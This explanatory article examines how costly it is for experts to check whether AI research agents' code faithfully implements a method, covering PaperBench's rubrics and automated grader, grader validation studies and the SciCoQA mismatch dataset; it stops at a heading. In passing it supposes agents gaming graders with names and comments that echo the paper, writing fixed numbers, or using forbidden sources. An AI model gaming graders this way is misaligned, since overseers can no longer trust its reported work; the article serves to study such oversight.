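# The cost of expert checking as a limit on verifying AI research agents

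## What a faithfulness check is and why it takes an expert

An AI research agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that plans experiments, writes and runs the code, and reports the results with little human help. A faithfulness check determines whether the agent's code implements the method described in the paper or plan. Code can run without error and produce good results but still fail this check. Programs can do part of the checking, but people who know the method have mostly had to judge whether the code implements it. Agents now write code and papers faster than those people can read them.

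### A worked example

Take an invented case. A paper proposes a way to train a language model by reinforcement learning: the model answers questions, receives a reward for each answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and shifts towards the answers that earned more. Raw rewards make training unstable, so researchers usually normalise them, which here means subtracting an average first. The invented paper subtracts a running average $m$ that carries over from one batch of answers to the next:

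$$a_i = r_i - m_{t-1}, \qquad m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,\bar r_t$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ in batch $t$, $\bar r_t$ is the average reward in that batch, and $a_i$ is the adjusted reward used in training. Training makes an answer more likely if $a_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

An agent tries to replicate the paper, but its code computes $a_i = r_i - \bar r_t$, which subtracts the batch average instead of the running average. Suppose the running average is 0.40 and a batch has four answers.

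| Rewards in the batch | Adjusted rewards, paper's method | Adjusted rewards, agent's code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, −0.40 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, −0.75 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.40, −0.40, −0.40, −0.40 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Nothing crashes, because both versions return four numbers. In the mixed batch the signs agree, so the model learns in roughly the right direction. But when every answer in a batch is right, or every answer is wrong, the agent's model learns nothing, while the paper's method still learns. If the paper claimed that a memory across batches helps with very easy and very hard questions, the agent's run doesn't test that claim, because its version has no memory. Most readers would still call the run a successful replication if it scored 70.6% on a mathematics test where the paper reported 71.2%.

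Researchers disagree about which average to use. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, a comparison of reinforcement learning techniques for language models, describe papers that recommend opposite ways of normalising, some within the answers to one question and some across the whole batch. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) gives a version of PPO, a standard training algorithm, that divides each reward by a running standard deviation. The final score is a poor guide to which version someone ran. *Magistral* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model, compared three options, including no normalisation, and found no significant difference in test performance. The swap can still do harm, because Liu and colleagues found that most such techniques are sensitive to the model, the data and the reward, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that averages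 taken over small batches are noisy.

To catch the swap, a checker has to find the formula, which may be in an appendix, and know that a running average requires the program to keep a stored value from one training step to the next. They then have to look for that value in the code. A function named `running_norm` and a comment that repeats the paper's wording are not evidence that it exists, so the checker has to trace which function the training loop calls and whether some setting switches it off. The checker may also be able to detect the swap from the logs, since adjusted rewards that add up to zero in every batch suggest a batch average. But only someone who knows the algebra would think to add them up, and they can do so only if the agent saved them.

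A reviewer who reads only the paper, and not the code, would find nothing wrong here because the agent's write-up repeats the original description. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), review scores for papers by all three agents studied fell when reviewers also had the code and logs.

### Running, matching and implementing

The example separates three questions that people tend to treat as one: whether the code runs, whether the numbers match, and whether the code implements the method.

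Software can check whether code runs, but matching a paper's numbers to their sources is harder. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced numbers in agent-written papers back to the agents' result files. Simply searching those files for each value accepted 87–95% of the numbers that the papers had attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. For example, one reported result, 0.1000, occurred 24 times in an agent's files, and the best-fitting entry was a configuration setting. Still, a careful person can trace a number to its source without a deep understanding of the method, and software can do a useful share of this work.

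Reproducing a reported result does not show that the code does what the write-up says, so someone still has to read the code. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, manually audited 96 code repositories from AutoSOTA, an automated research system. The code reproduced the reported metrics in 33 of them, but eight of those 33 contained code that did not match the write-up. In one report, the improvement on a causal-inference dataset was attributed to a technique called propensity-feature augmentation, but the evaluation code implemented a different technique. Eight in 33 is not a general rate, because all the repositories came from one system and the auditors could not verify another 92.

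*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, explains why by comparing replication with ordinary software repair. In software repair, people write hidden tests before the agent starts and design them to fail plausible but wrong fixes. In a replication, the agent's only target is a number in a table, and nothing in the original paper rules out a wrong implementation that happens to produce a similar number.

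Such tests also work for some parts of a method. A test for the running average would take a few lines. But someone has to know to test the running average, and several other matters are hard to check with a mechanical rule.

An algorithm's name in the code can be wrong. The grading protocol in *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) requires reviewers to verify an algorithm by reading the code, not by its label, and lists failures of this kind. One is CMA-ES, a search method that adapts the shape of its sampling distribution, written without the adaptation step. Another is NOTEARS, a method for learning cause-and-effect graphs, written as plain Lasso, a regression method that doesn't learn a graph. Both would run and return plausible output.

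Papers also leave choices unstated. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) examined agents repeating a social science study and traced persistent errors to four decisions about building the sample that appeared in neither the article nor its supplement. Each decision had several defensible readings, and the choice among them changed the sample by up to about 1,000 respondents. A checker who finds such a difference must decide whether the agent departed from the method or filled a gap in the paper. Some departures do not matter. An agent that uses 0.95 instead of 0.9 in the running average has probably still followed the method, unless the paper is about that constant.

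### What a check costs

The cost of a check, counted in expert-hours (hours of work by someone able to judge the method in question), has four parts.

| Part | In the worked example | When it falls due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning the method | Reading the paper closely enough to see that the memory across batches is the point | Once per paper |
| Writing criteria | "Subtracts an average that persists between batches" | Once per paper |
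| Reading code and outputs | Tracing what the training loop calls; adding up the logged rewards | Once per submission |
| Settling disputes | Deciding whether 0.95 in place of 0.9 counts as a failure | Mostly once per submission, though a ruling on what a criterion means carries over |

The criteria usually form a rubric, a list or tree that graders use to mark the work. PaperBench, a benchmark of paper replication, is the best-known example. The smallest items in a tree-shaped rubric are called leaf criteria, and a grader marks each one pass or fail.

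If $L$, $W$, $R$ and $D$ stand for the hours that go into learning, writing, reading and disputes, and $n$ agents submit code for the same paper, then

$$\text{hours per submission} = \frac{L + W}{n} + R + D.$$

*LMR-BENCH* (2025), which tests agents on reproducing language-modelling research, gives figures for both annotating papers and evaluating submissions. Its organisers recruited 30 specialists to annotate a sample of 40 papers, with three examining each paper. Annotating a paper took roughly five hours on average, and evaluating a code submission took about ten minutes. Including annotation, a single submission therefore takes five hours and ten minutes, while thirty submissions for the same paper take an average of twenty minutes each. Ten minutes is short, and $R$ would be much higher if the specialist had to read a whole repository.

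By this formula, the cost per attempt is low for benchmarks because many agents attempt the same paper. For an agent that writes a new study every time, $n = 1$. Nobody can reuse the criteria, so each study incurs the full cost of checking.

A budget for expert checking can easily omit the time spent resolving disagreements. Shen and colleagues had three language models propose possible problems and three authors verify each one. They settled disagreements by discussion, then inspected the repositories in which no problems had been found. The protocol in *AutoResearchClaw* sends a leaf criterion back for a second ruling if two reviewers' scores differ by more than 0.20. The disagreements were mostly about partial implementations, where the right judgment is ambiguous even after a close reading of the code.

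### Handing the grading to a model

An automated grader is a language model, with or without tools, that grades work in place of a person. Some papers call it a judge or a verifier. Researchers mainly use it to read code and outputs, though some also have models write the grading criteria.

Validating a grader means measuring how often it errs. Testers run the grader on work that human experts have already graded and count the disagreements, treating the experts' grades, or expert labels, as correct. They can also run it on work with known errors. Either way, the test work must resemble the work the grader will be used on, because a grader that does well on single functions may do badly on a repository of forty files.

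Suppose experts have graded 100 leaf criteria and found that the code fails 20 of them. The automated grader then grades the same 100.

| | Experts: fails | Experts: passes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grader: fails | 15 | 9 | 24 |
| Grader: passes | 5 | 71 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are right, here 15 of 24, or 63%. Recall is the share of true failures that the grader finds, here 15 of 20, or 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, and is closer to the lower of the two. Here it is 68%. The grader agrees with the experts on 86% of items, but this overstates its performance, because a grader that passed everything would agree with them 80% of the time and find no failures.

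A checker can also flag too much. One automated checker that Shen and colleagues used for comparison had perfect recall but an F1 of 46%. Their figures imply that it flagged 94 of the 96 repositories when only 28 had a problem, so anyone relying on it would still have had to read nearly all of them. Their own system flagged 39 and was right about 23, a precision of 59%.

What a checker's scores mean also depends on whether it certifies good claims or flags bad ones. The checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built certifies good claims. Human annotators agreed with 78 of its 85 certifications, a precision of 92%, but it certified only about a quarter of the claims. Most of the rest were also sound, so treating "not certified" as "wrong" would have rejected many good claims.

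Without validation, it is hard to know which of two graders to believe. Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-graded 30 submissions from a public benchmark of research agents, using the official instructions and rubric but a different model and surrounding software. Their grader passed twice as many submissions as the official one. The number of expert labels needed to settle such a difference can be calculated statistically, and it is larger than many studies collect.

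### How much there is to check

The material that checkers need is often missing. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working research systems and found that 83% release their code, but only 38% release either the random seeds, which are needed to repeat a run exactly, or the execution traces, which record what happened in it. The sample is small and one person did most of the classifying, but a second person agreed about which materials were released in 90% of the cases they compared. In the running-average example, a checker could read the code for most of these systems but would have no logs to add up.

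Scientists' reports also suggest that checking has become a larger part of their job. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 600 scientists, who reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. As some stages of research got easier, the bottleneck moved to physical experiments and validation. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking AI output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves the average amount, a quarter is about an hour and three quarters a week. Hall notes that the survey recruited through online panels and may have drawn too many frequent users. The checking figures are more relevant to faithfulness than the shift in the bottleneck is, because much of the work at the new bottleneck is laboratory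 work, which has little to do with reading code. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that verification in computer science means reviewing code or a proof.

The person checking also needs the right expertise. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from academic scientists to ChatGPT. They found that, within the same kind of task, the scientists followed up on ChatGPT's output more often when the request demanded more expertise.

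Agents can produce papers much faster than specialists can check them. In the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied, the fastest agent took a median of 1.3 hours to run its experiments and write a complete follow-up paper, and someone could run a hundred copies at once. *LMR-BENCH* needed five hours per paper for annotation alone. At that rate, a specialist working full time would get through about eight papers a week. Automated graders could close the gap, but if a grader's error rates are unknown, its users are relying on one unchecked model to judge another's work. It remains an open question whether checking can keep up with output without untested graders.

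## PaperBench and the hours behind its rubrics

PaperBench, a benchmark OpenAI released in April 2025, measures how well AI agents replicate machine-learning papers from scratch. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) describe how they wrote the grading criteria with the original papers' authors, how long people need to apply them, and how they built and tested an automated grader to do it instead. Experts did not grade all of the agents' work, but the published figures allow a rough estimate of what that would have cost.

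### How the benchmark works

The benchmark covers 20 Spotlight and Oral papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). An agent gets one paper, plus an addendum with clarifications from its authors, and must write code for the paper's experiments and a script, `reproduce.sh`, that runs everything. The agent can browse the web but may not use the authors' code, and it doesn't see the rubric. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses and gave 10 of their 646 runs a score of zero.

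When the agent finishes, the organisers copy its submission to a fresh virtual machine and run its script there. Only output from this run counts as a replicated result, so an agent gains nothing by leaving a hand-typed table of results in the folder. The rerun offers less protection against a script that just writes out a fixed number. Agents' scripts finished in 5.5 minutes on average, against a limit of 12 hours, which suggests that few ran experiments on the scale of the papers.

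The grader then marks the submission against a rubric. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaf criteria in total, divided into three types.

| Type | What the grader decides | What the grader sees, besides documentation and the script | Leaf criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code Development | Whether the source code correctly implements an item | Source code | 3,674 (44%) |
| Execution | Whether running the script carried out a step | Source code and the run's log | 4,076 (49%) |
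| Result Match | Whether the outcome agrees with a result in the paper | The run's log and output files | 566 (7%) |

Code Development criteria come closest to testing faithfulness. One criterion for FRE, a reinforcement learning method with a network that encodes rewards, requires the code to sort each reward into one of 32 bins by rescaling it to between 0 and 1, multiplying by 32 and rounding down. A rescaled reward of 0.70 gives 22.4, so it goes into bin 22. But a rescaled reward of exactly 1 goes into bin 32, which is a thirty-third bin if the count starts at zero. A careful programmer would cap the bin number at 31, and the grader would have to decide whether the cap departs from the method.

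Starace and colleagues could in principle have used only Result Match criteria, since replicating a paper means matching its results, but they added the other types to give credit for partial progress. They also considered using only Code Development criteria, but in practice nobody can fully verify code without running it. However, graders of Result Match criteria don't see the source code, so an agent that gets the right number from the wrong method will pass those criteria.

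Each criterion has a weight that reflects its importance relative to its siblings in the tree. A leaf scores 1 or 0, and a parent's score is the weighted average of its children's:

$$s_{\text{parent}} = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, s_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

The same calculation repeats up to the root, which gives the submission's replication score. Suppose the invented running-average paper had a rubric with three branches: implementing the method (weight 2), running the experiments (weight 1) and matching the results (weight 1). The method branch has two leaves, "gives a reward of 1 or 0" (weight 1) and "subtracts an average that persists between batches" (weight 3). The agent that used the batch average passes only the first leaf, so it scores 0.25 on the method. If its experiments ran and its numbers matched, its total is $(2 \times 0.25 + 1 + 1)/4$, or 62.5%. It gets this score even though it left out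 the paper's main idea, so anyone checking whether a replication is faithful has to look at the leaves.

### What the rubrics cost to write

The organisers chose papers that were relatively easy to check. They used a language model to filter out papers that had too little detail to replicate, or that needed several machines, closed models or new human data. They also excluded papers whose authors seemed unlikely to be able to collaborate. They then read the remaining candidates and made 42 approaches to authors before 20 agreed to help. When an agent designs a study, the only author to consult is the agent itself.

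For each paper, two research engineers drafted a rubric and colleagues reviewed it over several rounds. One of the paper's authors, working under a formal agreement, then checked the rubric and answered questions, often over several more rounds. The answers went into the addendum. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other rubrics for the same paper would be equally valid.

PaperBench describes the effort behind its rubrics in three ways: "multiple weeks" per paper, "several full days" of an expert's time, and "many tens of hours" of labour. It doesn't explain how these fit together. The weeks run from first reading the paper to final sign-off, so they are probably calendar time and include waiting for replies. The days are probably one main writer's working time, perhaps 25 to 40 hours. The tens of hours cover both the rubric and the addendum, and probably count everyone involved.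 If each paper took 50 hours, which is only a round guess, the 20 rubrics took about 1,000 hours, or seven minutes per leaf criterion.

*PAPERBENCHX* (2026) took a similar total number of expert hours to PaperBench but covers many more papers. Its 93 replication tasks, in fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics, took over 1,000 hours of doctoral-level work, or about ten hours each. But each task covers one key experiment instead of a whole paper, and has 34 criteria on average, compared with PaperBench's 416. That comes to about 19 minutes per criterion, partly because the experts also had to write and run a reference solution. Narrowing the task reduced the preparation time per paper, but there is no sign that it reduced the time per criterion.

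More money would not necessarily have produced rubrics faster. A rubric writer must understand the paper deeply, and Starace and colleagues found it hard to train other people to write rubrics of the quality they wanted. OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest models of the time, was very good at explaining and summarising papers, but it and its peers struggled to write a reliable rubric from start to finish, even after extensive work on the prompts. The models' rubrics were also so complex that people found them hard to review. Starace and colleagues thought that people and models might do better together, or that models could criticise rubrics written by people. By August 2026, *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) had reported that a grader using automatically generated rubrics agreed well with human assessments.

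### What grading by hand would cost

When writing a rubric, the organisers kept splitting criteria until they judged that an expert who knew the paper could grade each leaf in under 15 minutes. At that limit, the average rubric, with 416 leaves, would take 104 hours to grade. One paper with 1,963 leaves inflates the average, but the median rubric, with 192, would still take 48 hours. In preliminary trials, experts took tens of hours to grade one submission by hand.

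For their cost comparison, however, Starace and colleagues assumed 12 hours per submission at a hypothetical $100 an hour. That looks low, since it allows less than two minutes per leaf for an average rubric. The table applies their assumption to all 646 of their runs, with a 30-hour version for comparison. The table is illustrative, since nobody graded the runs this way.

| Who grades | Cost per submission | Expert-hours for 646 runs | Cost for 646 runs |
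| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert, 12 hours each | $1,200 | 7,752 | $775,200 |
| Expert, 30 hours each | $3,000 | 19,380 | $1,938,000 |
| Automated grader | $66 | 0 | $42,636 |

Even the lower figure is about four years of full-time work for one person. The actual grading could have taken less time, because most of the agents in 2025 were weak, and an expert can quickly fail hundreds of criteria when the code for them is missing. A submission without a `reproduce.sh` file automatically scores zero on every Execution and Result Match criterion. Experts save less time this way as agents improve and submit more plausible code for them to read.

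PaperBench had 646 runs on 20 papers, so each rubric was used for about 32 submissions, and a rubric that took 50 hours to write added only about an hour and a half to each. Reading the submissions would have taken nearly all the expert time, and the automated grader removed that work. If a single new study needed 50 hours for the rubric and 12 for the reading, automating the reading would save only 12 of the 62 hours.

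### How the automated grader decides

Starace and colleagues' automated grader, SimpleJudge, grades one leaf criterion at a time. It usually runs on OpenAI's o3-mini, with some software around the model. For each criterion, it gets the paper, the addendum, any notes meant only for graders, and the preceding criteria for context.

The model also needs the relevant parts of the submission, which is often too long to read at once. For Code Development and Execution criteria, the software keeps only source code, documentation and configuration files. If these fit, the model gets all of them. Otherwise, it is given only the file names, ranks them by relevance to the criterion, and gets up to ten of the highest-ranked files. For Result Match criteria, the software looks for tables and similar text files that changed after the script began to run.

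The model then describes what it expects a correct submission to contain, compares this with the files, and gives a score of 1 or 0 with its reasons. Another model, GPT-4o, extracts the score from the answer. Grading a submission takes about 50 million input tokens (fragments of words), mostly because the grader rereads much of the same material for hundreds of criteria.

This procedure can misjudge faithfulness in both directions. The grader is told that it has received all the files and should treat anything missing as a failure. If the code for a running average is in a badly named file that ranks eleventh, the grader will probably fail a correct implementation. It may also see the function that computes the running average but not the configuration file that switches it off, and pass a method that the program never uses. An expert could open another file or add a print statement to find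 out. SimpleJudge can do neither, although for Execution and Result Match criteria it does see what the script produced.

### How JudgeEval tested the grader

Starace and colleagues built a separate test, JudgeEval, to validate the grader. It uses partial replications of five papers, four from the benchmark and one from their development set. Some replications were new, and others were modified versions of the original authors' code. People graded each one against its rubric to provide the expert labels. The table gives the F1 scores of several models as graders, averaged over papers.

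| Model used as grader | All criteria | Code Development | Execution | Result Match | Cost per paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | $0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |

PaperBench uses o3-mini as its grader because it was nearly as good as o1 at less than a tenth of the price. In its introduction, PaperBench reports the grader's overall score of 0.83 and calls it "a reasonable stand-in for a human judge". For faithfulness, the more relevant score is 0.72, on Code Development criteria. Random guessing scores 0.45 on these, so the grader got about halfway from guessing to perfect agreement. On Result Match criteria, it got almost nine-tenths of the way. Comparing numbers is evidently easier for a model than deciding whether code implements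 a method.

Starace and colleagues consider 0.72 acceptable for tracking progress on code criteria. That is reasonable for comparing two agents' average scores over thousands of criteria, because some of the errors will cancel out. It's much less reassuring for someone deciding whether one study's code is faithful.

PaperBench reports precision and recall for the grader overall, but only F1 for each type of criterion, so readers can't tell whether the grader mostly fails good code or mostly passes bad code. Passing bad code is the more worrying error when checking for faithfulness, and there is some evidence that models lean that way. In a similar test in *Idea2Plan* (2025), models graded research plans against yes-or-no questions. The best model, GPT-5, reached an F1 of 0.937, but every model tested wrongly passed items more often than it wrongly failed them.

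JudgeEval is also a small test. Even if it contains many graded leaves, they come from only five papers, which is a small number for estimating how the grader would do on others. Leaves from the same submission share the same code and author, so they can confuse the grader in the same ways. The replications may also differ from what agents produce. An agent's repository can contain abandoned attempts, duplicate functions and comments that describe broken code as working. A modified version of the authors' code probably has fewer of these, although Starace and colleagues found that authors' code is often incomplete or buggy.

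The test also didn't include any submissions designed to fool the grader. Starace and colleagues say they can't yet rule out loopholes and suggest adversarial submissions as future work. An agent trained to score well with this kind of grader might learn to write whatever raises its score, such as function names and comments that echo the paper.

### How well would a second expert do?

Starace and colleagues treat expert performance as ideal in their cost comparison, but they report no figure for agreement between human graders. Without one, we can't tell how much of the gap between 0.83 and 1 comes from the automated grader's errors and how much comes from criteria on which two experts would also disagree, such as the one about 32 bins.

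Other studies suggest that experts would disagree fairly often. In *Idea2Plan*, two annotators gave the same answer to 88.4% of questions. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), a benchmark of replication in the social and behavioural sciences, had three people with research experience grade each of 128 checkpoints. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.591, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *PRBench* (2025) is perhaps the most useful comparison, because it scores expert and model graders in the same way. Two experts who graded the same answers to professional questions had an F1 of 0.813 against each other, and the better model graders scored about 0.80 against the experts.

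*PRBench* is an imperfect comparison for SimpleJudge's F1 of 0.83, because its graders read a written answer rather than a repository and its F1 is calculated slightly differently. If the comparison held, 0.83 would be about as good as a second expert. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which tests models on grading long research reports, the best model agreed with people at an F1 of 0.76, at least 12 points below the best agreement between people. From this evidence, I think SimpleJudge was close to an expert on results and well short of one on code. A second set of human grades for the five JudgeEval papers would have settled the question, and would have taken perhaps 60 hours by the organisers' estimate of grading time.

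### Rubric detail and grader quality

Much of the labour in PaperBench went into splitting criteria until each was easy to grade. Starace and colleagues point out that a more reliable grader could use a less detailed rubric. An expert in reinforcement learning could work from "the method is implemented correctly", whereas a weak grader needs a separate line for the 32 bins. If that is right, better models could reduce the hours experts spend writing rubrics as well as the hours they spend checking submissions. Starace and colleagues left the trade-off between rubric detail and grader reliability for others to study.

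PaperBench reports one related trial of "pruning" a rubric, which means merging everything below a certain depth of the tree into a single item that the grader scores anywhere from 0 to 1. For one submission for one paper, pruning at depth three cut the cost of grading by a factor of ten and barely changed the total score. The paper calls this result preliminary and also reports cases where pruning worked poorly.

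The merged items in the trial still contained the text of all the criteria beneath them, so merging reduced the number of separate decisions but not the work of writing the criteria. The trial therefore doesn't show that experts can write shorter rubrics. A similar total can also hide errors that cancel out, such as passing a wrong averaging method and failing a correct data loader.

Scores between 0 and 1 may make grading less reliable. When *ResearchRubrics* allowed a middle grade for partial success, agreement between models and people fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.53–0.57. Part of that drop occurred because three options leave more room for disagreement than two. But partial implementations are also the hardest to judge, and graders using a pruned rubric have to judge more of them.

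Adding detail to a rubric does not reliably fix a weak grader either. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a way of clarifying rubrics without human labels. The clarified rubrics made model graders agree more with each other, but not with people. The detail in PaperBench's rubrics came from experts, including the papers' authors, so it may well have helped more. Still, the finding means that agreement among several models is poor evidence that a rubric is clear enough.

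### Scores and graders since 2025

PaperBench's original scores are now out of date. In the main experiment, the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an average replication score of 21.0%, and o1 had 13.2%. Changing the prompts and preventing the agent from stopping early raised o1's score to 24.4%. On three of the papers, the best of three attempts by people who had or were pursuing machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 scored 26.6%.

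Agents earned nearly all of their credit on Code Development criteria, which SimpleJudge graded least reliably. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 35.4% on these criteria, 1.8% on Execution and 0.7% on Result Match.

More recent scores rely on those criteria entirely. PaperBench has a cheaper variant, Code-Dev, which skips the rerun and grades only Code Development criteria. On this variant o1 scored 43.4% in 2025. In August 2026 Qwen, Alibaba's model developer, published these scores with the release of its Qwen3.8 model:

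| Model | PaperBench Code-Dev score |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 64.8 |

Agents have clearly become much better at writing code for these papers, but it is hard to say how much better because the grader also changed. Qwen used Claude Opus 4.6, a newer and probably stronger model than o3-mini, but did not report testing it against human grades. Starace and colleagues also found that Code-Dev scores were only weakly correlated with scores on the full benchmark, and warned that later models might have memorised the papers' public code.

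The grader's mistakes also matter more when scores are this high. If 10 of 100 equally weighted criteria fail and the grader misses half of those failures, the agent scores 95 instead of 90. The five missed failures are what a faithfulness check is supposed to find. A difference of two or three points between the leading models could easily come from grading errors.

*PAPERBENCHX*, which reruns every submission and grades the resulting evidence, reports less favourable results. Its best agent fully reproduced 13 of 93 experiments, scoring above 90% on each. The tasks come from other sciences and use specialised simulators, so the comparison with PaperBench is loose. PaperBenchX's grading is more careful in some respects. Programs check units, file formats and numerical tolerances, and a model grades only what needs interpretation, using an expert's reference results. Before admitting a task,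 the organisers also score workflows known to be successful, partly successful or invalid, to check whether the rubric tells them apart. But the grading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is also one of the agents being compared, so it may favour its own work.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) also provides recent evidence that rubrics find problems that tests miss. It gave agents refactoring tasks, which required them to reorganise code without changing what it does. Judged by tests alone, every model would have passed 60–80% of the tasks. Pass rates on the rubrics' mandatory items were about 15 to 40 percentage points lower, often because the agent left old code behind or only half finished the reorganisation. Experts wrote the rubrics but a model applied them, so the size of the gap depends partly on how well that model graded.

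The most direct test of that ability is *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 2,458 pairs of an agent's output and a human-written criterion, and had 18 models decide whether the output met the criterion. About two-thirds of the pairs involved research reports, and the rest involved full records of coding agents at work. Two groups of people independently labelled every pair and agreed on 90.4%. The researchers then settled the disagreements.

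They scored graders by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met criteria that the grader marked as met and the share of unmet criteria that it marked as unmet. Guessing scores 50.

| | Research reports | Coding records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best model | 94.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 89.4 (GPT-5.4) |
| Human annotators, average | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model | 85.6 | 72.3 |

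The best models did about as well as the people, which is far more encouraging for automated grading than JudgeEval's 0.72. Since OpenAI has released stronger models than GPT-5.4, current graders may do better still. But no single model was best at both tasks, and most did much worse on coding records, which were about seven times as long as the reports. Smaller models were also more sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Grading several criteria at once saved money but lowered accuracy. Taking a majority vote over repeated gradings helped, with diminishing returns.

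These results don't transfer directly to faithfulness. The coding criteria cover whether the agent did the task, kept track of its plan, used its tools properly and followed the project's rules, but not whether the code implements a method from a paper. Peng and colleagues also removed criteria that were ambiguous, combined several conditions or called for a subjective preference. This makes the labels cleaner, but a faithfulness rubric can't always avoid such criteria. Peng and colleagues recommend validating a model in the setting where it will grade before relying on it.

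The labels took people about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per pair. That includes labeling each pair twice and settling disagreements, so one reading of a pair took roughly six minutes. At that pace, grading an average PaperBench submission once would take about 42 hours, three and a half times what Starace and colleagues assumed in their cost comparison.

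## SciCoQA and the search for mismatches between papers and code

PaperBench's automated grader uses criteria that experts spent days writing. SciCoQA, a dataset released in January 2026, tests whether a model can work without such criteria. The model gets a paper and its code repository and has to list the places where they don't match. An expert checking a new study has a similar task, because nobody has written a rubric for it.

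Few reviewers do this reading. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) collected comments from scientists who assessed human and AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. One was impressed that an AI reviewer had looked at the code, and said they seldom did so themselves because of the time it takes. *Position* (2026), a paper on making published results easier to verify, calls checking code against papers "a long shot", citing reviewers' workload and the computing it would need.

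### Collecting the mismatches

*SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) defines a mismatch as a meaningful conflict between the method in the paper and the one in the code. The definition excludes ordinary bugs, settings users can change in a configuration file, and routine engineering details. The January version had 611 mismatches. The April 2026 revision has 635, of which 92 are real and 543 synthetic.

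The real cases come from people who had already examined the papers or their code. Some had used a paper's code and reported a problem on GitHub, a code-sharing site where such reports are called issues. Others had tried to reproduce a paper and published what they found. The table shows how the January version narrowed down these reports.

| Stage | GitHub issues | Reproducibility papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
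| Starting material | 10,636 issues | 171 papers |
| Candidates a model picked out | 232 | 132 |
| Candidates kept after manual filtering | 59 | 65 |
| Mismatches GPT-5 confirmed | 37 | 44 |

People checked by hand that each candidate met the definition. GPT-5 then used the paper, the code and the original complaint to determine whether the mismatch existed. For the revision, Gemini 3.1 Pro also verified and described cases, and the total rose from 81 to 92.

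GPT-5 rejected 43 of the 124 candidates that people had kept. Some of the 43 were probably false reports, but others may have been real mismatches that GPT-5 failed to detect even when given their location. Leaving those out would make the test easier for models.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych don't say how many hours they spent on the 364 candidates. Other people had already spent most of the expert time rerunning the studies or trying to understand the code. The supply of reports from such work is limited. Searches for repositories linked to biology and medicine turned up very few, so nearly all the real cases come from AI and related fields.

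The synthetic cases extend the dataset to physics, statistics and other sciences. GPT-5 read each paper with its code and proposed five small code changes that would make the code no longer match the paper, such as replacing one way of measuring a vector's length with another. The dataset keeps up to three changes per repository. On average, a change adds about two lines and removes about three.

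### Three types of mismatch

Baumgärtner and Gurevych sort mismatches into three types. The shares come from the project page, UKP Lab's *SciCoQA* (2026).

| Type | Real example | Share of real cases | Share of synthetic cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference: the code does something other than what the paper describes | The paper defines confidence as the average correctness of several answers; the code takes the maximum | 55.4% | 78.1% |
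| Paper omission: the code contains an important step that the paper leaves out | The code squashes two parameters into a fixed range | 31.5% | 11.8% |
| Code omission: the code lacks a step that the paper describes | The paper accumulates several training updates per round; the code stops after one | 13.0% | 10.1% |

SciCoQA also labels which part of the research each mismatch affects. Among the real cases, a quarter concern the algorithm and nearly a quarter concern the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce.

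The paper omission in the table involves FiLM, a technique that lets one input to a neural network adjust how the network processes another. It multiplies each internal feature $f$ by a scale $\sigma$ and adds a shift $\mu$:

$$\tilde f = \sigma f + \mu$$

In the paper, the scale $\sigma$ and the shift $\mu$ can take any value. The code first passes both through a sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so the code can never scale a feature up or shift it down. Suppose the network produces $\sigma = 2$ and $\mu = -0.5$. By the paper's formula, a feature of 3 becomes 5.5. The code turns the scale into 0.88 and the shift into 0.38, so the same feature becomes 3.02.

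A checker who starts from the formula will look for a multiplication and an addition and find both, and may well stop there. They have to start from the code and ask whether the paper mentions each operation to notice the sigmoid.

### What 22 models found

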